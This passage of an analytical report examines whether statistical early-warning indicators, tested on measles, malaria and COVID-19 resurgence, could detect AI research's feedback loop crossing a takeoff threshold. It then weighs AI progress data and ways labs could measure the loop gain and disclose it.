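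| Sparks | Rise in R per year | Median delay | R at the end of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.05 | 19 months | 1.08 |
| One a month | 0.25 | 9 months | 1.18 |
| One a year | 0.25 | 2.8 years | 1.71 |

A faster sweep shortens the wait but leaves the system further beyond the threshold when the outbreak begins.

In AI research, sparks are outside improvements, such as researchers' ideas, and they arrive far more often than once a month. With one spark a day and a rise of 0.25 a year, the median delay would be about six weeks. Most of the lag would come from the generation time, which makes a lead grow slowly just above the threshold.

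If a company waited for a visible speed-up and then cut AI's role in research back to its level just before the speed-up, the loop gain could still be above 1. Dibble and colleagues make a similar point about disease. If falling vaccination causes an outbreak, restoring vaccination to its level just before the outbreak may not be enough, because the disease may have crossed the threshold well before then.

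Bifurcation delay also complicates the hysteresis test described earlier, in which a company withdraws AI's help to see whether progress stays fast. If progress stays fast, that would suggest a fold, but bifurcation delay could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test at different speeds could distinguish the two. Both leave a gap between the level of AI help at which progress speeds up and the level at which it slows down again. The gap from bifurcation delay shrinks when conditions change more slowly, as the overshoot does in the first two rows of the table, but a fold leaves a gap however slowly the company proceeds.

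## How the indicators have performed in epidemics, experiments and simulations

There has been no AI takeoff to test the early-warning indicators on, but epidemiologists have tested them on many diseases that began to spread again. An epidemic threshold is a transcritical bifurcation at a reproduction number R of 1. Researchers can estimate afterwards when R passed 1, and in simulations they know the date.

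Most of these tests score an indicator by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen record of a system approaching its threshold than in a randomly chosen record of a system that is not. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A score near 0 means the indicator reliably falls where theory predicts a rise.

### Diseases that came back slowly

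Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, simulated a measles-like disease that returns because vaccine uptake among babies falls steadily from 92% to 70% over 15 years. They used five models, ranging from a single population in which anyone can infect anyone to a network of individuals who meet in schools and households.

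R reached 1 between 9.6 and 15.6 years after uptake began to fall, depending on the model. In all five models, the autocorrelation of monthly cases rose before then. One year before R reached 1, the mean and the variance scored between 0.75 and 0.83, while the autocorrelation and the ratio of variance to mean scored between 0.67 and 0.81. A score of 0.8 means that a stable disease shows a stronger warning signal than a returning one in one comparison out of five. The standard deviation as a percentage of the mean was unreliable, as the epidemic formulas predict.

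In *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (2022), Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues fitted a model to weekly measles reports from four cities in Niger between 1995 and 2005, and used it to simulate what happens after a large outbreak. The outbreak leaves few people susceptible, and R climbs back to 1 as births slowly add more. For each run, they compared the indicators in the second half of the climb with those in the first half.

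When an outbreak had left almost nobody susceptible, the climb was long, and the mean, variance and autocorrelation often scored close to 1. The climb was short and the scores were low in most cities after an outbreak that left half the usual number susceptible. In the simulations, outbreaks left fewer than half the usual number every time in Niamey, but only 26% of the time in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez. The indicators would therefore have given little warning after a typical outbreak in three of the four cities.

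They also tested the opposite transition, in which rising vaccination eliminates measles. As the threshold approached, the variance fell and the autocorrelation was a poor guide. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) explain why the variance fell in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*. Health services usually count new cases, and the variance of such counts tends to follow their mean, so it shrinks as a disease disappears. Whether an indicator rises or falls can therefore depend on what is being counted, as well as on how close the threshold is.

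### Malaria in Kericho

*Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) reports the best-known success on real disease data. Two fairly isolated tea plantations kept monthly counts of malaria cases from 1965 to 2002. The drug chloroquine controlled the disease at first, but the parasite gradually became resistant. In April 1993, cases reached two and a half times the previous monthly high.

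Harris and colleagues examined the period from December 1981, when chloroquine still worked fully, to the outbreak. They calculated ten statistics in a moving 40-month window and measured each trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a series rises throughout, 0 if it has no trend and −1 if it falls throughout. To find out how often chance would produce such trends, they repeated the analysis on 10,000 random shuffles of the months.

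Nine of the ten statistics rose. The variance had a τ of 0.79, and 3.9% of the shuffled records showed a trend at least as strong. The autocorrelation had a τ of 0.74, which 6.4% of the shuffled records matched or exceeded. When the data were added one month at a time, the evidence from autocorrelation strengthened sharply about two years before the outbreak, while the variance became significant only four months before it.

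There are three reasons for caution. First, moving windows overlap, so they easily produce trends. The average number of cases rose without a break, yet about 16% of the shuffled records had a trend as strong. Second, shuffling removes the ordinary link between one month's cases and the next, which a stable disease also has, so the shuffled records are a weak comparison. Third, Southall and colleagues say that nobody has tried the method on records without a transition, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

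Finally, Harris and colleagues dated the threshold to the month of the outbreak. Because of bifurcation delay, R may have passed 1 well before then, and the variance keeps rising after the threshold. Some of the warnings may therefore have come after R had already passed 1.

### Animals in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by keeping control populations in a stable environment. In a 2010 experiment, John Drake and Blaine Griffen drove some populations of *Daphnia*, or water fleas, towards extinction by making their environment worse, and kept others in stable conditions as controls. The controls showed how much the indicators vary even when the environment is stable.

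Southall and colleagues describe the alarm rule that came out of this work. An analyst puts several indicators on a common scale, adds them up and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its long-run average by two standard deviations. The rule needs no threshold fixed in advance, because the average and standard deviation are updated with each new measurement. It detected the onset of the deterioration. Other researchers have since applied it to collapsing populations and to COVID-19, but as of 2021 nobody had validated it on simulated diseases.

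### The second COVID-19 wave

COVID-19 gave researchers dozens of threshold crossings to study within a few months. Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators from daily case reports in 27 European countries, starting when the reproduction number R was lowest after the first wave and stopping at its next peak. Theory predicted that nine of the ten indicators would rise.

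Of the 270 combinations of country and indicator, 22 showed a significant rise and 61 a significant fall (counted here from the paper's table). No country had more than three rising indicators.

Dablander and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation. Lockdown cut R from 3 to 0.5 over 25 days, and R stayed there for a time before rising to 1. When R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days, the variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave, as the theory predicts. When it stayed there for 50 days, both fell at first, and the autocorrelation did not rise.

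This is because the first wave was still dying away. In the simple epidemic model, with R at 0.5 and infections that last ten days, the recovery time is 20 days, so a thousandfold fall in cases takes about 140 days (calculated here). The median country took only 42 days to go from its lowest R to its highest. The indicators were therefore measuring the decline of the first wave instead of small fluctuations around a steady level.

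The simulated variance fell less before a second wave than without one, so an analyst with both cases to compare could have told them apart, but an analyst of a real country's data has no such comparison. The standard test checks whether an indicator rises more than it would if there were no trend, and it missed nearly every simulated second wave.

Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which the indicators work in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*. They studied ten places where COVID-19 returned in 2020 and grouped them by how slowly R had risen and how close the random fluctuations were to a normal distribution. In the six places that fitted the theory better, the variance scored 0.67 or 0.71, depending on how they removed the trend. The autocorrelation scored about 0.52, hardly better than chance. In the other four places the variance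 scored 0.20 or 0.09, because it usually fell.

The longest warning was five days, in Luxembourg, which tested more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000. The scoring period ran until five days after the threshold was crossed, so part of the modest success may reflect changes that came after the crossing.

The two studies disagree about Luxembourg. Dablander and colleagues used new daily cases over 75 days and found one indicator rising there and four falling. Proverbio and colleagues used the number of people infected at the time and looked for a rise within 14-day windows. An analyst in the summer of 2020 would have had to choose between these methods without knowing which would give a warning.

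Counting generations allows a fair comparison with AI. In the measles simulations, R took between about 270 and 440 generations of 13 days to reach 1. In the COVID-19 data, R went from its lowest point to its peak in about ten generations of four days. If the loop gain of AI research rose from 0.6 to 1 at 0.25 a year, and each loop took half a year, the approach to 1 would last about three generations. AI research would then be closer to the second wave of COVID-19, when the indicators mostly fell, than to measles. All these generation counts are calculated here.

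Dablander and colleagues conclude that estimating R directly and forecasting when it will pass 1 may be about as easy as using the indicators, and more reliable.

### When the data contain something else

Case counts also include people who have a different illness. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated measles in a city of 500,000 where other diseases cause similar rashes and tests are sometimes wrong. They ran 100 simulations in which R rose to 1 and 100 in which it stayed below 1.

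They tuned the alarm separately for each indicator and measured its accuracy as the average of the share of approaching outbreaks it detected and the share of stable series in which it did not go off. With a perfect test, accuracy was 72% for the mean and the variance and 62% for the autocorrelation, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then used a test that is wrong 10% of the time. If the other illnesses arrived at a steady average rate, the indicators worked about as well as before, even when those illnesses caused seven times as many cases as measles. If the other illnesses came in outbreaks, as rubella does, and were just as common, every indicator scored within 0.05 of chance.

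Steady background cases add a similar amount to the variance in every period, so the trend remains visible. Outbreaks of another disease add variance and autocorrelation that change over time, which hides the measles signal. The number of contaminating cases therefore matters less than whether they come in outbreaks.

### False alarms and the prosecutor's fallacy

A warning is useful only if stable systems rarely produce it. Boettiger and Hastings measured the trade-off between detecting transitions and raising false alarms on three records: a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, one of Drake and Griffen's *Daphnia* populations, and an Antarctic ice core from before an ancient climate shift.

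They fitted two models to each record, one with a constant recovery rate and one in which the recovery rate falls towards a fold. They then simulated 500 new records from each model and checked how well two methods could tell the two sets apart. One method looks for a rising trend in variance. The other, called model comparison here, checks which model fits the record better.

| Record | Measurements | Crashes detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Crashes detected by model comparison, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, when it detects 90% of crashes | False alarms from model comparison, when it detects 90% of crashes |
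|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

Rising variance was no better than guessing for *Daphnia* and the ice core, even though the simulated systems met the theory's assumptions. The ice core results show that the choice of method can matter as much as the length of the record. Model comparison, however, requires the analyst to specify in advance what kind of transition to look for.

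One of the simulated stable systems also had an autocorrelation trend of τ = 0.7 by chance, almost as strong as the trend in Kericho.

Most published tests start from a system known to have collapsed and look back for rising indicators. Boettiger and Hastings object that this leaves out false alarms, and in another 2012 paper they called the resulting mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor commits it by arguing that because an innocent person would be unlikely to match the evidence, a defendant who matches is unlikely to be innocent. This ignores how many innocent people there are. Similarly, finding warnings before many collapses does not show that a collapse usually follows a warning.

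Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are approaching a tipping point. If variance performs as it did for the simulated population, it gives a warning for 25 of those 100 and a false alarm for 45 of the other 900, so only 36% of the alarms are correct. If it performs as it did for *Daphnia*, 10% are correct, the same share as picking systems at random would give. A study of only the 100 systems approaching a tipping point could not measure the false alarm rate.

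Studying only systems that collapsed causes a second problem when some of the collapses happened by chance. A series of random disturbances can push a stable system to the edge of its basin, where it moves slowly because the slope is almost flat. The last part of its record can then resemble critical slowing down, although the system's stability never changed.

Better methods reduce these errors but do not remove them. Southall and colleagues report on a method by Brett and Rohani that learns from simulations how to combine several indicators. It detected the return of whooping cough in every US state where it came back, but also gave false alarms in 30% to 50% of states. If one state in ten were at risk, between 18% and 27% of its alarms would be correct (calculated here).

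Researchers usually test the indicators by comparing a system approaching its threshold with one in which nothing changes. Southall and colleagues point out that indicators that pass this test can fail when the comparison system is changing without approaching a threshold, for example because doctors have begun to report more cases. AI research is always changing, so this test would make the indicators look more reliable than they would be in use.

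### Signals without a tipping point

Some false alarms come from systems whose fluctuations really do grow, even though no tipping point is near. Troude and colleagues model how one-way influence can cause this, using two quantities, n and r. Each recovers on its own at rate α, while n influences r with strength κ and r influences n with strength 1/κ. As κ rises, the influence becomes more one-sided, but the strength of the feedback loop, κ × 1/κ, stays at 1.

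With α = 2, the slowest recovery rate is 1 at every value of κ, but raising κ from 1 to 10 increases the variance of r about 13-fold and its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.29 to 0.51 (calculated here from their equations). A time series of r alone would therefore show both standard warning signs, even though the system would be as stable as before.

Researchers could tell this case from a real loss of stability if they measured both quantities. Troude and colleagues propose estimating the direction in which disturbances grow before they die out, and tracking how far the system has moved in that direction. This requires measuring many variables together, whereas most disease studies have only a single series of case counts.

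Critical slowing down can also be real and still lead nowhere. In 2013 Sonia Kéfi and colleagues published a paper whose title states the point: *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. A simple example is

dx/dt = a − 0.2x − x³.

As a rises from −1.2 to 1.2, the equilibrium moves smoothly from x = −1 to x = 1 without disappearing or becoming unstable. The recovery rate is 0.2 + 3x², so it falls from 3.2 to 0.2 at x = 0 and then returns to 3.2. With shocks of constant strength, the variance rises 16-fold by x = 0. Until then, an analyst would see the warning signs of a tipping point, although this system has none.

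In Burtsev's model, if speed stayed constant, a loop gain that peaked at 0.95 and then declined would leave the same kind of record.

Growing shocks can also cause false signals. Tredennick and colleagues would infer that shocks are growing when variance rises but autocorrelation does not. To estimate the recovery rate from variance alone, an analyst would need a separate measure of the shocks' size.

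### Forecasting when a transition will come

A rising indicator does not show when a system will tip. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to estimate the date. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. So they estimated the recovery rate in a moving window, fitted a line to its square and extended the line to zero, which is roughly when the tipping point is due.

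In the simulations, a slowly rising condition either stopped short of a fold tipping point or passed it. The method separated the two cases well when the tipping point was close and the forecast covered a short period. Its forecasts got worse quickly over longer periods, even in this ideal setting.

They also showed several ways in which the forecast fails:

- **The condition turns back.** If it rises towards the fold and then falls again, the line still predicts a tipping point. Forecasts were much worse for a mixture of runs that peaked just short of the fold and runs that peaked beyond it.
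- **Another process hides the slowing.** If part of the system always recovers at a constant, fairly slow rate, the measured rate shows no trend until the process that matters has become the slowest, shortly before the tipping point.
- **A slow system tips a fast one.** The faster system may pass its own tipping point while the slower one is still in the middle of tipping. Any warning about the faster system then covers only the duration of that event, however slowly the original condition was changing.

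If a slow change in how companies organise research were itself a fold, it could set off a much faster software loop in this way. Years of measurements from before the change would then give no useful forecast for the loop.

The forecast also depends on the type of transition. Suppose the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.8 per year over one year. The threshold is 2.8 years from the first measurement if the system is approaching a fold, and 5 years from it if the transition is transcritical, because the recovery rate then falls linearly (calculated here).

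The threshold would arrive long before there was enough data to tell whether it was a fold or a transcritical transition. After two years, the recovery rate would be 0.53 for the fold and 0.60 for the transcritical transition, a difference of about 12%. The usual formula for the sampling error of an autocorrelation implies that a recovery rate estimated over N recovery times has a relative error of about √(2/N). Reducing that error to 12% would take about 140 recovery times, and only about one passes in a year.

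Newer methods avoid this shortage of time but need data on more variables. For example, the vector autoregression in Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin's 2026 paper models several series together. It can separate processes that a single series would mix up, but researchers have to record every series at the same times.

### Which conditions mattered

The successes and failures differ most clearly in how fast the system approached its threshold. Malaria in Kericho and the measles simulations took about ten years or more to reach their thresholds, while the COVID-19 waves took weeks. The COVID-19 waves also lacked the required stable starting state, because R rose again before cases had settled. A fast approach can therefore make the indicators fall as well as shorten the warning.

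The evidence on steady shocks is less clear. Arnold and Ferrari isolated their effect in simulations, but Proverbio and colleagues grouped places by noise and speed together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. The 121 data points in the ice core were enough for one method but too few for the other.

Even when all four conditions held, the usual indicators gave only moderate evidence, scoring around 0.8 a year before the threshold. If the loop gain of AI research is rising as quickly as assumed above, we would expect flat or falling indicators whether or not a takeoff was near, so they would not be reassuring.

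## What AI progress data can show, and how to measure the feedback directly

Variance and autocorrelation are much harder to estimate for AI progress than they were for malaria in Kericho. The AI records are short, new scores arrive irregularly, and the organisations that compile them keep revising their methods. Measuring the loop gain directly is also difficult, but it does not require decades of data.

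### How much a short record can reveal

The length of a record limits what it can reveal, however accurate the measurements are. Like the recovery rate, an estimated variance has a relative error of about √(2/N), where N is the number of recovery times in the record. A record of T years at recovery rate k contains kT recovery times, which makes the relative error about

√(2/(kT)).

In the research equation, growth recovers from disturbances at a rate of about k = 1.1 per year. An estimate of the variance would therefore have an error of about 55% with six years of perfect data, and 78% with three. Detecting a warning requires comparing the variance in an earlier window with that in a later one. With two three-year windows, the variance would have to rise roughly eightfold to be significant at the 5% level (calculated here). It only triples in the most favourable case worked out earlier, where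 the loop gain rises from 0.6 to 0.9 before research has time to speed up.

Autocorrelation is no better as an indicator. In the same case, its true quarterly value rises from 0.69 to 0.90, but estimates from short series tend to be too low. With twelve quarterly values, the average estimate would rise from about 0.43 to 0.59, with a sampling error of about 0.24 on the difference, so the analyst would measure a fall about one time in four.

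### The series that exist

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the index on which Cunningham and colleagues base their 15% threshold. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks so that comparisons between models can outlast any single test. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a model's expected score is

1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra.

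The record score over time is the obvious series to analyse, but records come at uneven intervals. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and no other model had led for much more than three months. If capability rose in a straight line and the record caught up with it at each release, the variance of the gap between them would be proportional to the square of the time between releases. Moving from yearly to quarterly releases would cut that variance by a factor of 16, even if the research itself hadn't changed.

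Companies also choose what to release and when. They may never release a disappointing model and may hold back a good one for months, so a bad quarter in the lab may not show up as a low score. Which version they release also affects the score. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, November 2026) points out that two unreleased Anthropic models appear to be alternative versions of public ones. Their scores differ from those of the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

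The index's past scores also change. Because Epoch estimates everything together, adding a benchmark can shift the scores of old models, and Epoch added seven benchmarks in mid-2026. It then switched to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, which hardly affects the long-term trend. But the indicators depend on fluctuations of about that size, which is also the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

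Capability estimates also vary with how saturated benchmarks are handled. When every model scores close to 100%, a benchmark does little to distinguish them, and a perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite capability. Epoch therefore treats 100% as 99.9%. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like the reasoning test ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A cut-off of 99% would make it 22 points (calculated here). The full model reduces this effect by combining many benchmarks, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice of cut-off still matters.

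METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Once AI completes nearly every task in a test set, the estimate depends on the few it fails. The resulting random error raises the variance of a series of estimates and lowers its autocorrelation. If half the variance of a series were measurement error, a true autocorrelation of 0.76 would appear as 0.38.

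Time horizons measured on benchmarks may also be a poor guide to research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Algorithmic efficiency is closest to the quantity in the research equation, but nobody publishes it as a regular series. Researchers infer it from the progress that extra training compute does not explain, and outsiders have had poor estimates of that compute since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of annual growth that range from 1.5-fold for pretraining at small scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The price of AI is easier to observe. Using five benchmarks, Roodman (2026) estimates in *The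 plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. Cheaper chips and changes in profit margins can also affect prices, so a fluctuation in price may not come from research.

The table shows how little each record could reveal even with perfect measurements. The errors are based on an assumed recovery rate of 1.1 per year.

| Series | Length | Error of the variance from length alone | Main difficulty |
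|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record scores since GPT-4 | 3.7 years | 70% | Irregular releases, revised history |
| METR time horizons | 7 years | 51% | Too few tasks that are hard enough |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 7 years | 51% | Few direct observations |
| Price of a given performance | Under 4 years | About 70% | Includes hardware and pricing |
| OpenAI's experiments per researcher | Under 2 years | About 100% | Measures activity, not progress |

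Daily or weekly records inside labs could avoid some of these problems. A lab could record how much compute its current method needs to train a small model to a fixed standard, and update the figure after each accepted change. That series would not depend on release dates or a changing mix of benchmarks. If recovery takes about a year, though, the series would still need to run for years to cover enough recovery times.

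Splitting the record by team would solve this if the teams were independent. Fifty such teams followed for two years would supply about 110 recovery times, enough to cut the error to 13%. But teams in one company share tools and models, so the fluctuations that fade slowly near the threshold are common to all of them. The differences between teams fade quickly even at a high loop gain, as the gap between the two labs does in Burtsev's network.

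Frequent records are more useful for timing the steps of the loop. They could show how long a new method takes to reach the next model, and what fraction of AI-run experiments lead to a change the lab keeps. OpenAI already tracks code changes, experiments, agent use relative to labour costs, how researchers divide their time, and an internal version of the ECI.

### Estimating the loop gain from three factors

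Cunningham and colleagues break the loop gain into three factors that researchers can estimate separately:

R = return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency.

The return to research is the ratio q/b from the research equation, estimated from the past growth rates of efficiency and effort. It equals 1 if efficiency and effort both triple each year.

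The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency comes from comparing ECI scores with training compute across models. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 per unit of natural log). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, but they note evidence against this, since some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

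With these two values, R reaches 1 when one more index point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If AI gave no benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and R is about 0.56, which earlier sections rounded to 0.6.

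The fourfold figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from the staff's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported. A randomised trial in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't measure how much more research they did. The table shows the loop gain we calculate from each figure, if it described the whole 16-point rise.

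| Gain in research productivity | R if efficiency triples each year | R if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 0.84 | 1.77 |

In the last column, research effort still triples and the return to research rises to 2.1. The published estimates of efficiency growth are therefore enough on their own to move R across the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would lower R again. The share of OpenAI's compute that goes to coding agents has risen a hundredfold, which suggests that research effort may now be more than tripling.

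An average over 16 points can also hide a recent crossing of the threshold. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold, but the average would still be 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response of research to capability, without asking researchers how productive they feel. If a lab spends its money where it adds most to research, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1% times AI's share of research spending. The response is then that share multiplied by the improvement in AI labour per index point, which older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3.

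This method gives lower values of R. At the upper figure of 0.3, running AI would have to account for just over half of all research spending for R to reach 1, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not be enough. An R of 0.56 would require a share between 29% and 58% (calculated here). No lab publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. At a share of 10%, R would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The method could be too pessimistic if better AI can do kinds of research that no amount of weaker AI could.

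Researchers can also directly measure the returns to extra spending on AI labour. A METR team let AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. An agent whose gains level off quickly can save researchers a lot of time without adding much to the loop gain.

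### What a change of pace implies

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the conclusions of METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that year with access to internal data on staff, computing, and both released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

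METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute.

These figures allow a rough check on the loop gain, R, using this report's own calculation. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. At 6.5 points per unit of logarithmic growth, the increase corresponds to 2.1 extra units a year. If AI caused 80% of that, it raised the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency from 1.1 to about 2.8. In the research equation, growth settles at 1.1/(1 − R), so R would be about 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the all-developer estimate, and 0.15 and 0.76 at the two ends of METR's range.

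The match with the survey-based figure is weaker support than it looks, because both calculations rely on the 6.5 and on efficiency tripling each year. The second also relies on METR's guess of 80%. If research has not yet reached its settled speed, R is higher than this method's estimate.

If a new training technique caused the speedup, most of the apparent AI effect disappears. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed once, about a year later. Both trends were roughly straight before and after the change, which suggests that the same technique arrived later at Anthropic. METR also thinks that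 factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

More data on the trend would only partly settle this. A single new technique makes the trend line steeper but leaves it straight, and so does a loop gain that rises to 0.6 and stops. Only a loop gain that keeps rising makes the line curve upwards. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for acceleration at a single breakpoint, and Epoch plans to develop methods for detecting more gradual acceleration.

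### Company thresholds and economic trackers

Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines the company's August report, concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed that threshold, although it agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. A company and an outside reviewer with access to the same data can therefore disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

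Other proposals would track the automation of research. Burtsev describes measures of how widely staff use AI, how researchers spend their time, and how AI affects later scientific and engineering progress. Only the effect on later progress bears on the loop gain, and it is the hardest to measure.

Economists look for signs of takeoff in the wider economy. The Takeoff Tracker in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve series, including productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. For each series, the lab fits a trend with autocorrelated noise to data up to 2019, then simulates how the series would have varied if its trend had stopped in 2010. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

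In June 2026 the tracker rated two series as strong evidence, three as mild and seven as neutral, and the lab saw no decisive sign of takeoff. If the trends had stopped in 2010, two or three of the twelve would still be above the 80% line by chance. Both series rated as strong evidence were already rising before 2019, so their ratings reflect old trends continuing rather than a recent break.

The tracker is not a test for critical slowing down, because it treats autocorrelation as background noise when testing whether a series has moved. It would probably also react late. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. If the narrow abilities accelerated first, research could pass its threshold while productivity statistics stayed normal.

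### Following one improvement round the loop

A lab could also measure the loop gain by experiment. It would follow a single improvement, such as a new model that researchers adopt, and compare its effect on the next model with its effect on the one after that.

In Burtsev's delay equation, the lead from an improvement fades and returns in successive waves because the loop has a delay. The quantity to compare is each wave's total lead, added up over the whole wave, for instance in index points multiplied by weeks. A wave starts and ends at zero, so the total drag on it must equal the total feedback that created it. Each wave's total is therefore exactly R times the total of the wave before (derived here).

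Comparing peak heights could make a strong loop look weak. In the earlier example with R = 0.9, the second wave peaked at only 33% of the original lead because it was wider. If the waves overlap, researchers can compare the sum of all of them with the first. The ratio is 1/(1 − R), which is 2.5 at R = 0.6 and 10 at R = 0.9.

A lab could run the test in this order:

1. Give a new model to some research teams, chosen by lot, while the others keep the old one for a few months.
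2. Record every change that each group contributes to the training method, and how much compute it saves.
3. Train small versions of the next model with and without the extra changes from the first group, to measure how much of the advantage reaches a successor.
4. Repeat the comparison with the successor.

The teams with the new model will probably find some ideas that the other teams would have found a few months later. Their advantage shrinks as the others catch up, and R includes this shrinkage. A trial that stopped after a few weeks would miss the shrinkage and overstate the loop gain.

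Two trips round the loop take about a year if each takes half a year, compared with the 56 years needed to observe ten recovery times at R = 0.9. The precision would still be modest. If the lab measured each wave to within 20%, the ratio would have an error of about 28%. A result of 0.6 ± 0.17 would be fairly good evidence that research is below the threshold, but 0.9 ± 0.25 would leave the question open.

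Other problems would be harder to fix. Teams share code and talk to each other, so the control group would soon benefit from the new model too. Labs learn from each other's products and papers, so a trial inside one company would miss the improvements that come back through competitors. Withholding the best model from part of the staff would also slow a company down in its race with other labs. Labs might accept a smaller trial, such as one that delays access by a few weeks for randomly chosen teams.

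Even a partial trial would improve on the existing evidence. According to the Redwood programme's post *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, any high-quality randomised trial of how labour inputs compound would be strong evidence. The best existing statistical study, according to the same post, has confidence intervals that include the threshold in every field except one, a type of logic-solving software.

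### What labs would have to publish

Most of the missing numbers are ordinary business records. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs, how much compute has been used to train models since 2024, how labs divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Where a randomised trial would cost too much, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The improvement-tracing test also needs records of which changes came from AI and how long each took to reach the next model.

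Labs have reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The Redwood programme's post notes that existing transparency laws largely do not require labs to disclose this kind of evidence, and argues future laws should.

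Publishing the loop gain would reveal much less than publishing the records used to calculate it. Because the gain is a ratio, a lab could report it each quarter with its margin of error without revealing any method, budget or unreleased score. Outside auditors with the kind of access METR had could check the calculation.
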